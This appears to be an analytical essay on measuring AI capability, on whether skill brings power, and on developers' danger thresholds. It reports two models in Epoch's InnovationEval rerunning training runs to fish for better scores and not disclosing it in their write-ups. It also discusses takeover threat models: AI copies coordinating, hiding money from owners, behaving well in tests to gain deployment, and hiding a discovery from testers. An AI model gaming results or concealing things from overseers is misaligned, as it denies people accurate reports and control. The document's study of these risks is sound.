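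de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a similar surprise. A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at finding insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August 2026 they could solve important open problems in mathematics, and de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, dropped the objection. Mathematicians' failed attempts had shown that these problems were hard for people, but not that people were close to any absolute limit.

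Medical diagnosis also had room above human performance. In June 2025 Microsoft AI published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which describes a test where AI systems and generalist physicians diagnosed difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had to ask questions and order tests before they named the illness. The best AI system was right 85.5% of the time, against about 20% for the physicians, who had to work without reference materials. The gap would probably be smaller if the physicians could look things up, or if the AI were compared with the best specialists on cases in their own field.

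A program can quickly verify a formal proof, and a person can quickly check a diagnosis against the published case. This lets developers reward a model for correct answers during training, and lets other people recognise a correct answer that no human had found. Neither is easy in diplomacy or long-term strategy, where plans can fail through bad luck and mistakes can take years to show. AI may improve more slowly there, as the poor results METR found on judgement tasks suggest.

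Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon be far better than people at strategy, but much stronger evidence against assuming that human experts are already near the limit. In fields where results can't be checked quickly, an AI system could surpass the best humans without anyone being able to prove it.

### How a small edge wins at chess

A small advantage can decide nearly every contest if it applies many times. Suppose a grandmaster avoids serious mistakes on 98% of moves and a chess program does so on 99.9%, a difference of less than two percentage points. Over a 40-move game, the grandmaster avoids serious mistakes entirely 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰), while the program does so 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰).

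The same thing happens over a series of games. A player with a 100-point Elo lead has an expected score of 64% in a single game. If there were no draws, that player would win more than 99% of 101-game matches.

The gap between people and chess programs is far bigger than 100 rating points. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, while rating lists for programs put the best above 3600. The two scales are only loosely comparable, because programs mostly play one another. If they were directly comparable, Carlsen would be expected to score less than 2% against a program rated 700 points above him. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that modern programs owe their strength to neural networks as well as fast calculation, and that the networks supply something closer to judgement.

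Chess programs have much less room to outperform one another. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, and the best programs draw so often that organisers of computer tournaments start games from unbalanced positions.

A war or a political struggle could magnify a small edge in the same way, provided it involves many decisions and the weaker side can't change the rules. But unlike chess players, the two sides rarely start with equal resources. A grandmaster with an extra queen should beat even the best program in a slow game.

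Winning more contests doesn't necessarily create more value. A supermarket that uses AI to write better adverts takes most of its new customers from rivals. A contest can therefore have a lot of headroom for strategic advantage but very little for economic output.

### Where each measure tops out

The measures of capability run out of room for different reasons, and people can read only some of them before harm occurs.

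| Measure | Where it tops out | What stops it | Can people read it before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 100%, or less if the answer key has errors | The test has no harder questions | Yes, before release |
| Capability index | No fixed top | A shortage of benchmarks that the best models find hard | Yes, before release |
| Time horizon | No fixed top | The cost of writing long tasks and timing people on them | Yes, if the tasks are long enough |
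| Pretraining loss | An unknown minimum | Text is partly unpredictable | Yes, before the later stages of training |
| Share of paid work AI could do | 100% | There is no more work to include | Yes, from samples of tasks |
| AI revenue | Roughly the size of the economy | Customers' budgets and competition | Partly, but it misses systems that nobody sells |
| Economic growth | No known top | Slow tasks and slow adoption | Often not |
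| Energy under AI control | The Sun's output, without travel to other stars | Physics | Not for harms that need little energy |
| Universal intelligence | At most 1 | The weights add up to no more than 1 | Only through rough approximations |
| Optimization power | The logarithm of the number of possible outcomes | How finely the analyst divides the outcomes | Only in tests with harmless goals |
| POWER | 1, if rewards run from 0 to 1 | The highest possible reward | Only in simplified models |
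| Empowerment | The number of bits the agent's actions can carry | Limited actions and senses | Partly, from test runs |
| Strategic advantage | Winning every contest that matters | Nobody is left to beat | Partly, from realistic exercises |

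## The risk argument, premise by premise: does skill bring power?

The risk argument has three premises: AI systems will reach capability level L, a system at level L could cause a catastrophe, and some such system will do so. The last of these concerns goals and misuse, but the other two depend heavily on how one defines L. Here is how they fare under five definitions:

| Definition of L | Will AI reach it? | Could a system at that level cause a catastrophe? |
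|---|---|---|
| Task skill: beats the best experts on tests in most fields | Very likely, and already true in some fields | Only if skill brings power |
| Skill at tasks that tend to bring power, such as hacking | Likely | Plausibly, depending on its position |
| Economic output: does most of the paid work that people do at a computer | Likely, if people adopt it | Plausibly, because much of the economy would depend on it |
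| Control over physical technology: runs industry without human help | Disputed: Cotra expects it within about ten years, Lee in about 50 | Very likely |
| Strategic advantage: could dominate all rivals | Hard to support in advance | Almost certainly, by definition |

Moving L down the table makes the danger claim easier to defend but the forecast harder, and it doesn't strengthen the whole argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks AI has a 95% chance of reaching very high task skill and that such skill has a 20% chance of bringing catastrophic power. The chance of both is 19%. If the same person defines L as catastrophic power, the danger claim becomes certain, but the chance of reaching L is only 19% (or a little more, since a system like the wired one could get there without much skill). It is a mistake to combine the 95% from the first definition with the certainty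 from the second.

If L is a level of task skill, the danger claim depends on the premise that skill brings power. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* identifies that premise as the middle step in the best-known recent case for alarm, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It summarizes the book as arguing that superhuman AI is coming, that it will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power well. A review of the book on the legal affairs site Lawfare treats it as an open question whether AI with harmful goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

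### Carlsmith's compromise

Carlsmith uses the definition in the second row of the table. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system has to automate these tasks almost completely, but it could be very bad at everything else.

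This definition keeps the forecast testable and includes worrying skills like hacking, while ruling out ones that obviously don't matter, like solving crosswords. But it assumes that the power goes to whoever does the task. If a brilliant speechwriter wins an election for a candidate, the candidate gets the power of the office. A task can also come to bring less power, as hacking would if everyone's software became much more secure.

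The definition also leaves out what the system has access to. Carlsmith further requires the system to make plans in pursuit of objectives and to understand how gaining power would affect those plans. But a system that can only answer questions may still count as a planner, so the sealed system could meet every condition without being able to hurt anyone. Carlsmith accepts that some systems fitting the definition might not be very threatening, and doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

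Building such systems is only the first of six premises. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
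| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%, though Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. The 40% for disempowerment is the most relevant figure here. Carlsmith thought that AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage were less likely than not to go on to disempower everyone. If disempowerment were certain at that point, the total would rise from 5% to 13%.

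Most of the reasons for this doubt concern the system's circumstances. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best human organisations, which will have AI of their own. To hack successfully, it has to beat the defences of its time, and how much money it can get depends on its starting position. If training it took enormous computing power, improving it could take even more. Carlsmith also expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and changes in how people build AI, although these might not be enough.

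### Why skill might not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power, not intelligence. Human biology has changed very little since prehistoric times, but people today can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to disaster into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop the first step, so they try to give AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining much power. They would give each system only the access its task requires, make its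 actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety limit. They expect companies to do much of this for commercial reasons, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Their analysis explicitly excludes military AI, which is a serious gap in an argument about who will have power.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, as it is commonly defined, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is instead skill with abstract ideas, then the people with the most of it, such as physicists, aren't the most powerful. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful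 because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, while Richard Trevithick died in poverty despite inventing the high-pressure steam engine.

Grace makes a similar comparison between Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and institutions that help strangers cooperate. Intelligence seems to bring fairly modest rewards within a single society too. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, which is higher than about 98% of the population, earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

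Grace also warns against confusing what a person can do with what a society can do. It took about a hundred thousand people in the Manhattan Project several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with help from John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. So there is little reason to expect an AI system somewhat smarter than a person to invent even better weapons by itself.

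### Copies instead of a lone genius

Unlike von Neumann, a model can be copied. If a hundred thousand people worked on the Manhattan Project for three years, they did 300,000 person-years of work. A million copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do ten million person-years in a year and match the project's total in 11 days. The copies could also coordinate better than people do. In a comment on Patel's post, a reader argues that people depend on leaders partly because they have to combine different abilities, whereas thousands of nearly identical copies could cooperate on the same goals in ways that people would find hard to prevent.

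This is a good answer to the comparison with a lone genius, and Grace accepts much of it. On this view, the total amount of thinking that AI does is what matters. AI systems with a combined capability slightly above von Neumann's probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The reply is weaker where a project involves more than thinking. Most Manhattan Project workers built or ran the huge plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and faster thinking would not have finished those plants in 11 days.

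Tests of task skill can't measure this advantage. If two companies have the same model, but one can run a thousand copies and the other ten million, the model will get the same score on every benchmark for both. The number of copies depends on computing power, which is part of a system's position and which someone has to supply.

Companies are also groups that can do far more than any one person, and Grace points out that the usual argument for AI risk would seem to imply that they will destroy the world too. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that companies differ because they consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. An organisation made entirely of AI copies would not have these restraints.

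### Access that people hand over

Limits on a system's access work only if people apply them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Scott Alexander and colleagues, argues that the least cautious users will determine how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts rarely use modern AI for high-stakes predictions, such as which patients will develop sepsis. Alexander and his colleagues reply that doctors simply started asking ChatGPT for advice. In one study, 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies.

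All these figures are old for AI, and use has presumably grown since. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A system that all three relied on would have plenty of power even if no hospital used it.

An AI that only gives advice has limited control, since a doctor, for example, can ignore a bad suggestion. But people who get good advice a thousand times in a row tend to stop checking it, and then the difference between advice and control is small. Commercial pressure for reliable AI may not reduce the risk much. Carlsmith notes that a system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well in tests, because people would then deploy it and give it more influence. Grace expects distrust to hold AI back, because employers who can't be sure what a system values may prefer people or simpler tools. That seems right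 for jobs where AI is only slightly better, but distrust would probably matter less if AI were much better.

An AI system can gain power this way without outwitting anyone, because people hand over access to systems they find useful. They may do so even if the system is no more skilled than the wired system. Exam scores don't measure which accounts AI systems can use or how many of their decisions go unreviewed, so anyone worried about this should track both.

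### Could skill make up for a poor position?

A system that starts with little access might gain more through skill. It could steal money, break into computers to run extra copies of itself, or persuade people to help. The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would stop a superintelligent system. Good passwords keep out most criminals but not Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. An organisation that expects to face spies also checks the loyalty of its own staff, and the equivalent for AI is to make sure that systems don't have goals that would lead them to work against people.

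Grace sees no clear reason to expect greater intelligence to win out over greater resources in the long run. A simple calculation shows what that would take. Suppose David, an ordinary investor, has $1 million that grows by 5% a year, while Charlotte, a brilliant one, has only $1,000. She overtakes him after about 32 years if her money grows by 30% a year, and after about 11 years if it doubles every year.

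But Charlotte never overtakes David if her employer keeps her profits or if David gets a court to freeze her account. The money AI systems earn currently goes to their owners, much as Charlotte's profits would go to her employer. A system trying to build up wealth would need to hide some of the money or find people willing to hold it for the system. Skill would help with both, but people watching for this could make it much harder.

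### Humans, mice and jumbo jets

The examples of physicists, inventors and people with high IQs all compare humans with other humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the wrong comparison. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online supplement to their book, they accept that nerds don't run the world, but they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice rather than what separates nerds from jocks.

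The AI Futures Project similarly argues that there may be no good answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. It also cites a 2017 spoof paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Because size has many dimensions, people could argue about whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but nobody would argue about whether a jumbo jet is.

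The jumbo jet analogy convincingly shows that "more intelligent than a human" is a meaningful phrase. It doesn't support the premise that skill brings power, since a jet is far larger than its pilot but still goes where the pilot steers it. Carlsmith also points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A large gap in intelligence is therefore not enough to give one species control over another.

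Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that humans have abilities chimpanzees lack, such as building up knowledge over generations and cooperating in huge groups. AI may have these abilities too. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at extracting information from humanity's shared knowledge and at coordinating. Defining "intelligence" to include everything that gave humans power over mice makes the danger claim easier to accept. But it also makes the forecast harder to test, because a high exam score is much weaker evidence that a system has intelligence in this broader sense.

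### A hypothetical code-breaking model

A thought experiment helps show what each side gets right. In it, a company is testing an unreleased model, which finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects bank transfers and private messages.

The discovery would be mathematical and would require no robots, soldiers or followers. But if the company told its government, officials would probably urge banks and ministries to change their systems, even if nobody had used the weakness in an attack. A physicist who found it would get a meeting with powerful people. Purely intellectual skill can therefore create leverage in at least some fields.

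Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because experts can check a proof even if they distrust whoever sent it. They can't check a war plan in the same way, so a strategist needs a reputation before anyone will act on the plan, and Patel's point about trust applies fully.

What happened next would depend on who held the discovery and what they had access to. The company controls the test and can read the result, so it could warn the government, publish the method or sell it. A criminal gang with the same mathematics might choose differently, although it would also need access to valuable encrypted data. The model would gain no power from its discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this arrangement, in which people let a system become more capable without letting it become more powerful.

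The arrangement would be harder to maintain as the skill spread. Rival companies' models could probably find the same weakness soon, and open-weight models might find it some months later. Many organisations would presumably take longer than that to replace their cryptography.

If the conduct claim is about misuse, such a model is already a concern because it can give its users this kind of leverage. If the claim is about AI with its own aims, the model would also have to recognise the result's value and hide the result from its testers.

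### Chalmers's proportionality step

One reason to expect an enormous gap between AI and humans is that AI could improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers turned it into a step-by-step argument in *The Singularity* (2010). People will build AI as intelligent as themselves, and then AI more intelligent than any human. That system will be better than people at designing AI, so it can design a system more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. Eventually this leads to superintelligence, which Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

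The crucial step is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 50 generations multiply intelligence by 117. Chalmers recognises that returns might diminish instead. If a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never gets above about 21%. The argument therefore requires the improvements to stay large, even if every system can build a better one.

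Saying that something is "10% more intelligent" requires a ratio scale, which the usual measures of skill don't provide. A rise from 150 to 165 on Epoch's index is a 10% gain only because of where Epoch arbitrarily set zero.

Instead of a percentage, Chalmers's formal version uses a fixed amount. Each system has to exceed its creator's intelligence by at least the gap between the first AI that surpasses humans and whoever built it. This still requires an interval scale, as does comparing the distance from humans to superintelligence with the distance from mice to humans. The same series of systems can improve in equal steps on one scale and shrinking steps on another, so a few generations of steady gains on an index wouldn't prove that the process will continue.

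Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need general intelligence. It needs only a self-amplifying ability, meaning one where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more of it. Other abilities will also grow if they are linked closely enough to that one. The argument can therefore be tried on different measures of capability.

This premise fails on any measure with a maximum, such as a benchmark score or the share of paid work that AI could do. Systems could keep improving after reaching the maximum, but the measure would no longer show it.

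Skill at AI research is more likely to bring power, because AI systems that are better at research can build even better ones. But research also requires experiments, which take time and computing power and could slow progress, just as slow tasks hold back economic growth. Good ideas may also become harder to find. Nobody knows whether each generation's extra skill would outweigh these obstacles.

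The thesis is easiest to defend for physical production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new robots a year, as long as they have enough materials and energy. AI revenue can grow in a similar way when companies spend it on better models that earn more revenue. But robots and money are part of a system's position, so this growth could make the system more powerful without making it more intelligent.

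The thesis fails for strategic advantage if rivals improve at the same rate. Two evenly matched developers would still be evenly matched if both their systems became a thousand times better at research.

Even if research skill grows rapidly, the risk argument still needs the premise that power grows with skill. That premise is more plausible for a system far more skilled than any human, since it would probably have many more ways to gain power through persuasion, trade or hacking. But each new generation of systems needs computing power to train and run, so at least the early ones would depend on whoever owns the data centres.

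## Danger thresholds in practice

Developers and governments have to make decisions before anyone settles how much power a model's skill gives it. They set danger thresholds on things they can already measure, mainly the tasks a model can do, the uplift it gives people (the difference that access to it makes to what they achieve), the pace of AI research and the computing power used in training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed adding pretraining loss to these measures.

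| Measure | Source | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Anthropic, 2025 | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
| Uplift | OpenAI, 2025 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats |
| Pace | Google DeepMind, 2025 | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Pace | OpenAI, 2025 | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
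| Training compute | EU AI Act, 2024 | Above 10²⁵ operations, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" |
| Training compute | California's SB 53, 2025 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in 2026 | "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" |

Companies often revise their frameworks, so it matters when a threshold was published. For example, Anthropic's newer threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

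OpenAI measures uplift against the tools people had in 2021. If it used the previous year's AI as the baseline, each new model might add little, even after the total uplift since 2021 had become enormous.

California's law uses computing power to determine which models it covers, and it gives extra duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But it defines a catastrophe by its results, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident. Each large developer has to work out and explain in its own framework how a model's skill at tasks could give it the power to cause such a result.

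### Why ruling out a danger needs headroom

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. The model scored too high on most of the company's automated tests for them to show that it was below this threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it.

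METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 people were a random sample of staff, up to 18% of the company could have disagreed with them (at 95% confidence). People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it.

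METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its reasons included its own tests and the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that it had automated a key field of research. The second reason is sensible, but it can't help a company decide whether to release a model. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next model.

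A test can rule out a danger only if the model fails at something the danger requires. Suppose a threat requires a month of independent research and the longest test takes a day. A model that fails the one-day tasks almost certainly can't do the month of research, but passing them all doesn't show that it can. To rule out the threat, the tester needs tasks that the model can't do but that are no harder than the threat itself, and fewer such tasks remain as models approach the threshold.

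The model also has to fail because it lacks the skill, rather than because it has poor tools or refuses to take part. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) left out one of its eight tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 because both models refused to do it.

TasteVal, which measures skill at designing machine learning experiments and interpreting the results, shows that testers can leave a lot of room for scores above expert level. The model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of computing time. For most tasks, the highest possible score is a theoretical limit far beyond what experts achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

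They compare a model with the expert by how much computing each needs to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

On TasteVal, a model that needs 20 hours where an expert needs 40 has a multiplier of 2, so the benchmark can still distinguish between models that are better than experts. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. But if the danger level is expert skill at designing experiments, Opus 5.5 has already passed it, and measuring skill above that level doesn't help to show that the model is safe. The tasks have unusually quick feedback, though, so the result may overstate how well the model would do on slower research.

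### Uplift in a real laboratory

Uplift is closer to power over outcomes than a test score is, because it depends on what people do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring it by having novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in an attack, some with the model and some without. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

Written tests had suggested that the uplift in biology might be large. In 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues gave the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, to expert virologists and AI models. The experts averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%.

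*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helped in a laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and about half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use.

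Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore slightly negative, but the confidence interval ranged from a success rate three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

Unlike a saturated benchmark, the trial's full sequence was so hard that nearly everyone in both groups failed, which left very few successes to compare. With the control group's success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

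Results from smaller steps were more informative. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

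The trial also helps explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A novice may not notice mistakes that an expert might fix in a minute. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching them.

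The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on a virology exam didn't turn most novices into competent virologists in 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because the models tested are well over a year old and the results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended. It also tested beginners working alone, so it doesn't rule out greater uplift for a trained team. On the other hand, it gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which many attackers would struggle to get.

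A developer can add safeguards before it has conclusive evidence that a model has reached a danger threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for helping people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By September 2026 it was treating Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 for approved security and biomedical organisations, had not reached the higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

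### Has AI progress doubled?

In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for doubled AI progress, based on models it expected to have. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, it said that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because only the second is about an existing model. Acting on expected models gives more warning, but outsiders can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

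For months, it had been hard to tell whether the threshold had been crossed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

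METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's scores on its in-house capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so when the threshold is 2, the choice of analysis can determine whether a company has crossed it.

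METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

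The choice of baseline can hide an acceleration. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's finding, from earlier in 2026, that Opus 4.7 was only about one point above a trend line drawn through Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so one point was less than a month's progress. But some of the models used to draw the line were released after October 2025, when METR's faster period begins, so the baseline already included some of the acceleration Anthropic was looking for.

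Other measures of progress disagree much more:

| Measure | Faster period begins | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores on TasteVal | No change found | About the same |
| Capability index, all developers | October 2025 | 1.4 times |
| Capability index, Anthropic only | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Computing needed to match experts on TasteVal | December 2025 | 4.7 times |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI only | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

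The two TasteVal results come from the same experiments. The compute multiplier used to double every 14 months and now doubles every 3, while final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A model can reach an expert's score much sooner without its final score being much higher. Whether that counts as doubled progress depends on which matters more, the speed of research or the quality of the best result.

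### A fast company and a poor lone researcher

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can invent a new machine learning technique on its own, and the results seem hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a better way to train a model. Epoch compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

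Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gains on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models didn't fully reproduce the human technique's results either, even though they probably knew the technique from their training data.

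OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures something between task skill and power over outcomes. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

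These results can all be true because they measure different things. METR measured the progress of a whole company, in which people choose the projects and AI does much of the work. InnovationEval measured an AI system that had to do every step itself, so one weak step could spoil the project. OpenAI counted separate tasks that its researchers chose to hand over. METR had criticised Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job.

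An AI agent can speed up research even if it fails more than half the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour. The researcher spends half an hour checking every time and three more hours when the agent fails, which averages about 2.1 hours and makes the work about 1.4 times as fast. But if checking takes an hour and a half, because the agent exaggerates its results as the models did in InnovationEval, the average rises to 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

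Large productivity gains for individuals may have a smaller effect on the company as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though the paper describes this estimate as likely too high. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

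### Training compute

Computing power is the easiest measure to write into law. A common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put the model above the EU's threshold but below California's, even though both laws can be read as using the same measure.

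A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it gives more warning than any test of the finished model. It also can't saturate, since a larger number is always possible. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and better methods let developers get more capability from less compute.

The thresholds now miss models that people expected them to cover. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and in many cases far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. If his figure includes everything California's law counts, including reinforcement learning, most of the year's Claude models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

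Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. Ho and colleagues estimated that developers need roughly a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models every year. It would also cover large but mediocre models, whose developers would still have to do the paperwork.

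The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Training a model with computing power above a set threshold only creates a presumption that it has such capabilities, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Because the definition is relative, it keeps up with progress, but a model could stop counting as high-impact when its rivals improve, even if it is as dangerous as before.

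### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss gives credit for better methods as well as more computing. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is:

loss = −average of ln(p)

p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always 1/2, the loss is 0.69. If p is always 1, the loss is zero. Perplexity is e^loss, which turns the loss into a number of equally likely options. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were always choosing between two tokens.

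OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a fall that used to take three years takes about five months.

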